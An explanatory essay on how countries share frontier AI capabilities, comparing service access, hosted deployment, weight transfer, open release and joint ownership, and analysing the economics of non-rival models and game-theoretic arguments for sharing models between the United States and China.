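# International sharing of advanced AI capabilities and its enforceability

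## What countries share when they share AI capabilities

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in very few countries make them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the United States and China as the only producers in practice, and estimates that two countries account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

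A country without a frontier AI developer can still obtain advanced AI capabilities from a country that has them. The provider country is the one whose companies or government control the model, and the recipient country is the one that receives access to the model or a copy of it. Their agreement can take many forms, from a paid subscription to common ownership, and the form largely determines what the recipient can later do without the provider's consent.

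### Training, weights and chips

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of building a frontier model. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a web of simple computing units. When the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model using selected examples and rewards for good answers. Finally, developers add filters, an interface and other software to turn the model into a product.

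Training produces a file of numbers. Producing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars by the same report's estimate, and by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, staying at the frontier costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as the year before. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and one country can use it without leaving less for others (economists call such a good non-rival).

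The file is useless without compute, meaning the processing power of specialised chips. Running a trained model is called inference, and for a large model it takes a lot of hardware. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 as a model whose weights anyone could download. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the file. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of any single AI chip, so running the model takes many chips at once. Newer models also work through many intermediate steps before answering, so each answer takes more compute. A country that has the weights but too few chips can serve only a handful of users, or none.

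Most users never have access to the weights. They send a request over the internet to the developer's machines, which run the model and return the answer. When a program rather than a person sends the request, it goes through an application programming interface (API). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the usual choice for countries that cannot host a frontier model as either running a limited model on conventional servers at home or sending data to an outside provider.

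Using a model remotely differs most from possessing a copy when something changes. The host of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, and can also stop serving them. On 12 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic said it would disable its two most advanced models for all users, after the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals (Reuters, *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. A ministry running its own copy on its own chips would have kept working throughout. Remote users do keep the answers they have received, and can train another model on them to give it similar abilities, a technique called distillation.

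### Resources, access and money

AI models are not the only thing a provider country could share. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sort the possibilities by stage of production:

- Development resources are the inputs: compute, skilled people, data, and information about how to train a model. Several states could pool computers, for example, much as European states pool equipment for particle physics at CERN.
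- Access to systems covers the finished product, whether through an application, an API or weights that users can download. Subsidies and lower prices for poorer countries belong here.
- Financial proceeds are a portion of the profits or tax revenue that AI generates, which a company or a public fund would pay out abroad.

Money is the most flexible of these, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on roads. But it conveys no AI capability by itself, and it raises disputes familiar from foreign aid over who pays and who receives. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that money may do little for countries that want to take part in developing the technology.

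When countries share access to AI, the capability itself crosses a border, which raises questions about who can copy it, misuse it or cut it off. Chips and know-how matter to those questions mainly as support for access. Dennis and colleagues stress that each resource is worth little alone, since advanced chips do not help a country that lacks the engineers to use them, and neither chips nor engineers help people who are offline. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. Control also depends on how compute is provided. The owner of a cloud service can grant, adjust or withdraw a customer's computing time, whereas a delivered chip stays with the recipient.

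### Five arrangements

With **service access**, the provider runs the model and keeps the weights, and the recipient uses the model remotely, either for a fee or for free. This is already the usual way AI crosses borders. In January 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states, though not in some parts of Ukraine.

In **hosted deployment**, the model runs inside the recipient country on hardware that the provider still controls. The recipient's data can stay in the country, but the provider needs some assurance that nobody on site will copy the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes one technical basis for this assurance, which can protect the user's data, the model's weights, or both. The weights are encrypted in transit and in storage, and a protected part of the processor decrypts them only after the machine has shown that it is running approved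 software. The machine's operators normally cannot read them.

Companies already sell versions of hosted deployment. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, found 18 projects under way in the OpenAI for Countries programme in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. Partner governments can adapt the models to local languages and needs, but they do not own the models and cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems.

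The same survey divides the "sovereign" clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three grades, with the provider giving up more control in each. In the mildest grade, the American company runs everything, and software controls restrict where data goes and who can read it. In the next, a local firm runs the cloud using the American company's technology, as S3NS, majority-owned by the French group Thales, does with Google's. In the strictest, the site is cut off from the company's global network and staffed by local people with security clearance. Putting a frontier model on such a site would be close to transferring it, since the provider would keep control only through encryption and the recipient's need for updates. Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about how complete the disconnection is, and many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a remote shutdown.

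**Weight transfer** gives the recipient a copy of the model's weights, so it can run the model on its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a cautious version in which weights go over a secure channel to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. These bodies could adapt the model and sell access to it at home. If relations worsen, the provider can withhold the next version and refuse technical help, but the version already delivered will keep working.

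**Open release** means that the developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. The developer doesn't choose the recipients, so allies, rivals and criminals all get the same file, with at most a licence limiting what they may do with it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards far more easily than a closed model's, and can run it where no one monitors them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

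Under **joint ownership**, several countries finance, govern and hold a frontier model together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early outline of a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international public-private partnership that would develop or distribute advanced systems. Joint ownership settles who pays and who votes, but not where the weights are kept. For a jointly run allied project, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves open whether members would use the model through a central API or receive copies for licensed national bodies. A part-owner with only API access would have a vote but no more physical control over the model than a customer.

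| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who controls the hardware | Can the provider take the capability back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service access | Provider | Provider | Yes, at once |
| Hosted deployment | Provider, on protected machines in the recipient country | Provider, sometimes through a local partner | Usually; less surely at a disconnected site |
| Weight transfer | Recipient, and provider | Recipient | Not without the recipient's cooperation |
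| Open release | Anyone who downloads them | Each user | No |
| Joint ownership | The joint body, or its members if each gets a copy | The joint body or the member that hosts it | Depends on the charter and on where the weights are |

### Why countries share

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for sharing. The first is growth in poorer countries, which might otherwise get better services and higher productivity late. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A provider country may share to win partners and markets, draw others into common safety standards, make a race between states less dangerous, or spread defensive tools against cyberattacks and pandemics.

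Ethiopia illustrates how these motives lead to different arrangements. At early 2025 prices, moderate monthly use of a leading model through its API cost about $18, or roughly 17 per cent of the country's monthly GDP per head, though prices were already falling fast. A donor who cares about growth would pay part of that bill and leave the model on its current servers. Clinics and small firms with an internet connection could start using it at once, without anyone having to build a data centre.

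An Ethiopian government that puts self-determination first has reason to be wary of this offer, because the more its clinics rely on the service, the more it would lose if a foreign company or government withdrew it. It would rather get model weights, through a transfer or by downloading an open-weight model, so that it could adapt them to Amharic and Oromo and run them at home. This is slower and more expensive because it also requires chips, electricity and engineers. OpenAI argues that true model independence is out of reach for most countries and that they should aim for well-adapted access instead. OpenAI sells such access, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the hardware that Kimi K3 requires suggests that independence is indeed difficult.

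A provider government that wants Ethiopia's diplomatic support would prefer to share AI in a form it can later withhold, such as service access or hosted deployment through its own companies. The Ethiopian government would see dependence on the provider as a disadvantage, but for the provider it is part of the purpose and can become a means of coercion. Cheap API access could therefore satisfy the donor and the provider's foreign ministry while failing the Ethiopian government. Transferring the weights would do more for Ethiopia's self-determination, but it would leave the provider with less influence, and growth might have to wait until the chips arrive.

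### Monitorable and enforceable terms

Any such bargain contains terms, such as a recipient's promise not to pass the weights on or a provider's promise to keep the service running for ten years. A term is monitorable if another party could detect a breach with useful probability and in time to act. Timing matters because a provider that learns of a leaked model two years later, when better ones are freely available, can't use the information. A term is enforceable if somebody can prevent a breach, reverse it, or make the violator lose more than it gains.

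Some terms can be monitored but not enforced. The United Nations has long asked developed countries to spend 0.7 per cent of gross national income on foreign aid. The figures are public, so anyone can see which countries fall short, but no court or agency can make them pay. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the target, according to a count cited by Dennis and colleagues.

An AI provider can enforce an API rate limit automatically. In January 2025, for example, Google let people use its Gemini 1.5 Pro model free through the API for up to 50 requests a day. The server counted each account's requests and rejected any beyond the fiftieth, so Google did not have to inspect a building, read the answers or prove a violation to anyone. A user could get more requests by opening a second account, but each account was still limited to 50 a day.

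The rate limit needs so little monitoring because it prevents the breach. Punishment needs much more. Suppose that a breach brings a gain *G*, that the other party detects it with probability *p*, and that it then imposes a loss *L*. For a government that weighs only expected gains and losses, breaking the term does not pay when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

A ban on passing transferred weights to a third country relies on deterrence, because the recipient runs the model on its own machines and its requests don't pass through a server where the provider could refuse them. The provider must be able to find out about a breach and must still have something to take away. If the chance of detection is one in five, the recipient's loss when caught has to be more than five times its gain from the breach.

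## Which parts of an AI capability are non-rival, and which can be withheld

What a country gives up when it shares a model depends on whether the model is rival and whether it is excludable, two properties economists use to classify goods. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, as with a barrel of oil. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it.

Paul Samuelson made non-rivalry central to the theory of public spending in 1954. He defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Richard Musgrave added excludability. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* credits him with being the first to define a public good by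 both properties, in 1969. The four-way table in many economics textbooks comes, uncredited, from a 1973 book by Richard and Peggy Musgrave.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, fill in the table with international examples:

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
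| Non-excludable | Common good: fish in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate |

A good's place in this table can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio was once a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude listeners. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and governments prosecute theft. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) argues that rivalry depends on technology alone, while excludability depends on both technology and law. His example is computer code, which an owner can protect with encryption or a legal ban on copying.

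### Why clubs have a best size and inventors need to exclude

Samuelson's theory dealt with purely private and purely public goods. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share the goods in between, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone else's dues but makes the pool more crowded. The club is at its best size when the saving from one more member equals the loss from extra crowding. For a pair of shoes, the best club is usually one person. For a purely public good there is no upper limit, since a newcomer takes nothing from the others and would probably help pay for it. In a 1968 chapter, *Pure and Impure Public Goods* (Econlib), Buchanan adds that it is inefficient to exclude anyone from such a good once it exists.

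Romer's paper explains why inventors exclude people all the same. He imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another hundred workers, but it can use the same design again. If *A* stands for the design, *X* for the factories and workers, and *F* for output, then

*F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2 × *F*(*A*, *X*).

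If competition drives the price down to the cost of making one more drive, the firm's revenue covers the factories and wages but not the 10,000 hours of design work. A private firm will therefore pay for a design only if it can charge above that cost, which means keeping people who won't pay from using the design. Alternatively, a government can fund the work from taxes and let everyone use the result, as many do with basic research.

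### Sorting the parts of an AI capability

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, call a frontier model non-rival but propose that the United States and China split their inference compute roughly equally. These positions are consistent because an AI capability combines several goods, which differ in whether they are rival and whether they can be withheld.

| Part | Is it rival? | Can its holder withhold it? | Kind of good |
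|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes, while nobody else has a copy | Club good; public good after open release |
| Written training methods | No | Yes, until they leak or others rediscover them | Club good; public good once published |
| Engineers' skills | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Inference capacity | Only when demand exceeds it | Yes, account by account | Club good with crowding |
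| Safety knowledge | No | Partly, and often only for a time | Public good once published |

Training know-how takes up two rows because of Romer's distinction between a design and the ability to add. A design exists apart from any person and costs almost nothing to copy. The ability to add belongs to a person who can only be in one place at a time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. A provider country can send a training manual to ten allies at once, but if it sends the engineers who know what to do when a training run fails, it has to manage without them at home.

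Inference capacity resembles Buchanan's pool. Another country's requests hardly affect anyone when a cluster of chips is half idle. When the cluster is full, they lengthen the queue for everybody, and the host has to buy more chips or turn some users away.

### Open release as an impure public good

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) classifies frontier models as "impure public goods" (goods that are partly rival or partly excludable) or club goods, because they are useless without private goods such as compute and energy. Tan and colleagues compare an impure public good to a library whose books are free to all, but whose catalogue has grown so vast that ordinary readers can't find anything without hiring a guide. The books are still public goods, but the knowledge in them is available only to readers who can pay the guide.

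Open release changes a model's weights from a club good to a public good, but it doesn't change how the chips are classified. Even the weights may not become fully public. Tan and colleagues point out that the licence for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, contains restrictive terms and lets the company revoke it.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, give the shift a mathematical form. Their game has a developer that chooses how open to make its model and a second company that adapts it. Openness, *w*, runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). If *a* is the performance of the finished model and *c* a constant, the developer's cost of running it is *ca*(1 − *w*) and the adapter's is *caw*. Together they come to

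*ca*(1 − *w*) + *caw* = *ca*,

whatever the value of *w*. Opening the model moves the bill from developer to user without making it any smaller. This follows from how Qiu and colleagues set up the game, so it is not evidence about real costs, which could go either way. Rival hosting companies may serve an open model more cheaply than its developer would, whereas a ministry whose own chips sit idle at night will pay more per answer.

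Tan and colleagues argue that hosting open models is a commercial service which its owners can withdraw. They are answering the objection that a country doesn't need its own chips because hosting companies already run these models at affordable prices. A country that relies on a foreign host for an open-weight model has only access to a service, though it can move to another host or run the model domestically later.

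In the game, developers also keep their stronger models more closed, because they need outsiders to improve a weak model before it earns much but can sell subscriptions to a strong one without that help. Qiu and colleagues find this pattern in actual releases, where closed models have outperformed open-weight ones of the same generation. If commercial incentives alone decide what is released, other countries will usually be unable to download the models they want most.

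### An illustrative example of cost-sharing

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $0.2 billion a year to serve to one country. These figures are invented. Ten countries that share the model for a year pay 5 + (10 × 0.2) = $7 billion, or $0.7 billion each. If each trains and runs an equally good model of its own, they pay 10 × 5.2 = $52 billion. The $45 billion difference is the cost of nine duplicate training runs.

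With *n* members, each country pays $(5/*n* + 0.2) billion. Most of the saving comes from the first few members. The second member saves the first $2.5 billion, but the tenth saves each of the other nine only about $56 million. Joining saves the tenth country itself $4.5 billion compared with training alone. An established club therefore loses little by turning away a late applicant.

Romer's pricing problem applies here too. Serving one more country costs $0.2 billion, and a provider that charged every country only that much would never recover the $5 billion training cost. It has to charge more, find public money, or sign up members who share the training cost in advance. The example may also leave out a gain, because in Romer's model larger markets lead to more research and faster growth. That effect depends on the stock of trained people rather than the size of the population, so a populous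 country with few engineers would add less than its population would suggest.

Now suppose a chip shortage leaves the club with only enough chips to serve six countries fully. Its total bill falls to 5 + (6 × 0.2) = $6.2 billion. Six members would pay about $1.03 billion each and use the model as much as they liked, while ten would pay $0.62 billion each and get 60 per cent of the use they wanted. The shortage has made use of the model rival, although the weights are as easy to copy as before.

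Whether the six-country or ten-country club is better depends on how much benefit countries lose when they use the model less. If 60 per cent of the use brings 60 per cent of the benefit, ten countries together get no more from the model than six would with full use. The six then have good reason to refuse the other four, as long as full use is worth more to each of the six than its $1.03 billion bill. But countries would probably drop their least valuable uses first. If 60 per cent of the use brings 90 per cent of the benefit, ten countries get as much as nine would with full use, which is 50 per cent more than the smaller club gets.

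Even then, the original six might object. Each would save about $0.41 billion by letting the others in but lose a tenth of its benefit, so it would be worse off if it valued full use at more than about $4.1 billion a year. More chips would settle the dispute. At the example's prices, serving the other four countries fully would cost another $0.8 billion a year and require no further training.

### Use and advantage

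Goldstein and Salib write that sharing each new American model with China would be "effectively free". They are right about use, since American companies could still do everything with the model that they did before, but the United States would lose its lead. They also write that a shared model lets the country that is behind catch up at once, and that peace requires "giving up a shot at ruling the world". They think the exchange is worthwhile, and the next section examines their case.

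A lead is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more or better than somebody else. Suppose that a recipient would gain *U* from using a model, that serving it costs the provider *S*, and that sharing it transfers the value of the provider's lead, *A*, to the recipient. The recipient would then pay up to *U* + *A*, and the provider would accept no less than *S* + *A*. A deal is possible whenever *U* is greater than *S*, but a larger lead raises the price. If the model is useful only for staying ahead, *U* is zero and no price will suit both countries.

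Companies can negotiate a price for a commercial lead, but it is hard to see what sum would compensate a government for losing a military lead, because it cannot buy its security back later. *A* also depends on the recipient. A provider that wants to stay ahead of a rival loses little of that lead by sharing with an ally, as long as the ally doesn't let the copy spread.

When a foreign hospital uses a copy of a medical model that reads scans and suggests treatments, no patient in the provider country gets worse care. If the model helps contain an infectious disease, the provider country also benefits, because fewer infections abroad mean fewer at home. The provider country's hospitals and drug companies do lose an advantage over foreign competitors, but a licence fee can make up for that. By contrast, the objection to sharing a model that could help somebody design a pathogen is misuse, which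 would apply even if the provider didn't care about staying ahead.

A tool that finds flaws in software is harder to classify as rival or non-rival. Countries run much of the same software, so when a recipient's engineers find a flaw and the vendor fixes it, the provider's machines become safer too. But an intelligence agency that hoards unpatched flaws for its own operations loses any that are fixed this way. For that agency the tool is effectively rival, even though the file can be copied without loss. A hostile recipient could also use its copy to break into the provider's systems before they are repaired. To reduce this risk, the provider can give the tool first to maintainers of widely used software, wait for the repairs, and then share it more broadly, when attackers would gain less from it.

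A model that speeds up AI research gives its provider a lead that can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles the pace of research. If the provider keeps the model to itself, it does two years' work each year while a competitor does one, so the gap widens by a year's work each year. If both have the model and enough chips to run it, the gap stops widening. A provider that shares the model therefore gives up some of its current lead and the larger leads it would have had later.

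However, sharing the weights alone would not make the two countries equal. AI research requires chips, both to run the model and to test its ideas, and a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. Goldstein and Salib consider a more extreme gap, in which one side has one ten-thousandth of the other's compute, and conclude that the weaker side would be little better off than if it had none. A provider with most of the world's chips could therefore share even this model and stay ahead for some time.

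### How far safety knowledge is a public good

Blomquist and colleagues find that how easily countries can share AI safety depends on whether "safety" means the outcome or the means of achieving it. The outcome is a world where AI systems do not cause disasters that cross borders. As with a stable climate, nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's safety takes nothing from another's. Among the means, compute, research money and skilled people are rival and excludable. Research findings are non-rival, and although a company can keep them secret for a while, researchers in this field have usually published their papers and code openly.

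Public goods are hard to fund. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's 1954 argument that no decentralised pricing system can find the right amount of a collective good, because each person gains by giving "false signals" about how much he wants it. Governments asked to fund safety research for everyone have the same reason to play down their interest. Blomquist and colleagues mention one solution, the economist Mancur Olson's "privileged group", in which a state with enough money and enough at stake may pay for the good whether or not others contribute. The United States or China could be such a state, but if each acts alone, their rivalry may undo some of the benefit.

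The value of sharing a safety measure also depends on how countries' efforts combine. For a technique such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as specified, one breakthrough could serve everybody, so it makes sense to concentrate resources on finding it. Common testing standards, by contrast, need wide participation, or developers will move to wherever the rules are lightest. And where the least careful developer can cause harm everywhere, that developer's safeguards limit everyone's safety, which gives a leading country a selfish reason to share its own safeguards, even with a rival.

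Some safety work also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They list work that countries can share without passing on much capability: tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, incident response procedures, auditing tools, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. The work they list as entangled with capability includes alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), reliability improvements, and scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks too large or difficult for people to check unaided.

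The two lists overlap, since evaluation methods appear on both. Blomquist and colleagues also classify interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as entangled research, but later name interpretability tools among the things that countries might credibly separate from capability. A better test is probably whether an item would improve the recipient's model at ordinary work. A form for reporting accidents would not improve it. A training method that stops a model from making mistakes halfway through a long task would make the model safer, but also better at programming and hacking.

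Governments that value their lead therefore have a motive to withhold safety tools, even when sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. To address this, Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure. For example, an intermediary could test a foreign developer's model with another country's methods and report the faults. The developer would learn where its model is dangerous but not how its competitor had solved the same problem.

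## The argument for sharing frontier models with rivals

In a commentary dated 23 April 2025, Goldstein and Salib argued that the United States and China should jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. They start from a simpler idea, that each country could give the other its best model. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. A race for the most powerful AI is too dangerous. The winner might dominate the loser for good, and a country that expects to lose might start a war to prevent it.
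2. Disarmament costs too much, because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth that would come from it.
3. The owner of a model can copy it without losing anything.
4. If both countries have the best model, neither gains a decisive military advantage from it, and they have nothing left to race for.

Goldstein and Salib call a bare pledge to share "naive" because a country could build a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. Their solution is the joint laboratory, which would merge a leading developer from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory and split inference compute roughly equally.

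The plan includes no inspectors and no penalties. Each government could trust that it was at the frontier as long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every other developer. A month earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) wrote that the strongest systems will probably need industrial sites too large to hide. They cited the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia verified cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but conceded that its verification had since broken down.

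### The danger of racing and the cost of disarmament

The March article compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the starting line, might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. The first premise therefore depends on how close the race is, and an official who believes the United States is far ahead could accept the analogy and still favor racing.

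Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. This could happen if AI speeds up economic growth and the proceeds pay for better AI. A country that is already ahead then has good reason to invest more. Evenly matched countries gain little from their first steps, and each can cancel the other's progress by matching it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that even a clear leader in AI should worry that a rival will attack. If superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, could disable other countries' nuclear deterrents, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose the race would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the leader built it. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited.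 A large lead makes an attack more likely, because a rival that still expects to win has less reason to attack.

This reasoning assumes that AI will bring a sudden military leap. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if the advantage built gradually, other states could keep up and could recover from coming second. The first premise is most convincing to people who expect the most from AI, who are often the ones calling for a race.

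There is better evidence that racing weakens caution. An article in Lawfare, an American online magazine on law and national security, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that in military AI "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

The second premise depends on a difference between AI and weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up frontier models loses civilian benefits along with military ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon.

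However, countries could give up some kinds of AI and keep others. Katzke and Futerman propose a verified agreement against superintelligence that leaves civilian AI alone, and they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial work. That seems optimistic while the most capable systems are general models that a company can sell to both banks and armies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

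A slowdown is another option, and it would postpone most of the benefits rather than forfeit them. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States and China to slow AI development together, but both presidents rejected the idea, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) themselves now favour a mutual "pacing" deal, which the United States would obtain by threatening "throttling". The second premise therefore rules out complete disarmament but leaves several options besides sharing.

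### What free copying implies

The third premise holds for a model's weights, but not for the chips that run it. Babic and Wong (2026) build a larger argument on this premise in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They write that because countries can withhold AI models but do not use them up, the contest resembles a "stag hunt", a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.

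Suppose half a stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a rabbit 2, and going home empty-handed 0. A hunter who expects the other to cooperate with probability *q* should hunt the stag when 4*q* > 2, that is, when cooperation is more likely than not. With these payoffs, trust is enough to sustain cooperation, because neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who cooperates.

If one country would rather have the advantage to itself, so that deserting a cooperative partner is worth 5, then deserting is its better choice whatever the partner does. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust alone cannot secure cooperation. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), while Katzke and Futerman call it a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of a stag hunt.

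Free copying is compatible with both games, so the economics of software cannot determine which one applies. That depends on whether governments mainly want to survive or to dominate. Katzke and Futerman assume they mainly want to survive, because advocates of racing usually justify it as self-defence.

### Enmity and safety in a race

The fourth premise is that sharing removes the motive to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) offers a way to examine this premise with a model first published in a 2013 technical report. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

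A team values its own working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

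*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

with safety capped at 1. For two teams and *μ* = 1, safety is 0.5 when *e* is 1, and reaches 1 when *e* is 0.5. Halving enmity therefore lowers the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology and merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity.

The result is less favourable to sharing when the teams know each other's capabilities. Let *Δ* be the leader's lead in capability. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when the first amount is larger, so the most safety the leader can afford is

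*s* = *Δ* / *e*,

again with a cap of 1. Lower enmity still makes the leader safer, but so does a longer lead. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.4. If sharing halves both, safety stays at 0.4. If sharing closes the lead entirely, safety falls to zero unless enmity disappears too.

What a country shares, and when, therefore matters. Giving a rival today's model shortens the lead in the race for the next one. A promise to share the finished transformative AI works differently, because it makes losing less painful. The model can accommodate such a promise with a small extension. Suppose the loser expects to receive the winner's AI with probability *q*, and that receiving it fully makes up for losing. Its expected payoff when a rival succeeds is then

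*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)*e*,

which amounts to cutting enmity from *e* to (1 − *q*)*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, safety is only 0.2. If both teams put the chance of sharing at three in four, safety rises to 0.8. But they have to believe the promise while they are still racing, before the winner has had any chance to keep it.

A joint laboratory would also change the number of teams. If it replaced both national programmes, it would have no one to race against. If the national programmes continued alongside it, there would be three teams instead of two. In the version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, this would lower safety at full enmity from 0.5 to about 0.33.

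*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a later working draft, qualifies the finding that a smaller lead is dangerous. It models two states that repeatedly choose between deploying a risky technology and waiting until they understand it better. At moderate enmity, shared risk rises when the weaker state catches up. At high enmity, a capable state that is slightly behind gambles by cutting corners on safety, so the risk falls when it catches up. If relations between the United States and China are bad enough, sharing could make both safer even if those relations don't improve.

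*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide them. A reliable promise to share would presumably reduce the danger by making small leads less decisive. All these results follow from assumed payoffs, so they show which factors matter but don't predict how the US or Chinese government would behave.

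### Objections and replies

Many governments judge an agreement by relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival that may one day be an enemy. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* says the interests of the United States and China conflict over these relative gains. Both want humanity to survive, but they disagree about the distribution of power, and if the United States is ahead, sharing would shift power towards China.

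The security dilemma complicates the argument for sharing. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe, and the other responds, until both are worse off. Sharing could ease China's fear of falling behind, but it would increase America's fear of what China might do with the model. If either government misjudges the other's intentions, a step meant to reassure could start a new round of military spending.

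*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) supplies the best reply in defending a related policy, American restraint in developing powerful AI. Restraint is worthwhile because it benefits the United States itself, which would pay an enormous price for a preventive war with a near-equal. For sharing, this can be put as a comparison. If sharing lowers the probability of war from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a war would cost *W*, and the lead is worth *A*, sharing pays when

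(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *W* > *A*.

If a war would be fifty times as bad for a government as losing its lead, sharing is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of war by more than two percentage points. So even a government that cares only about its own security could rationally share. But nobody can measure the change in probability, and a government that expects its rival to use the model aggressively may think that sharing makes war more likely.

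Countries with equal models can also remain very unequal. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that the number of chips a country has matters as well as their quality. Two countries could use the same model to design drones, but one might be able to build a thousand a month and the other fifty. Goldstein and Salib address the difference in chips by proposing to split inference compute, which would make sharing expensive for the side with more compute.

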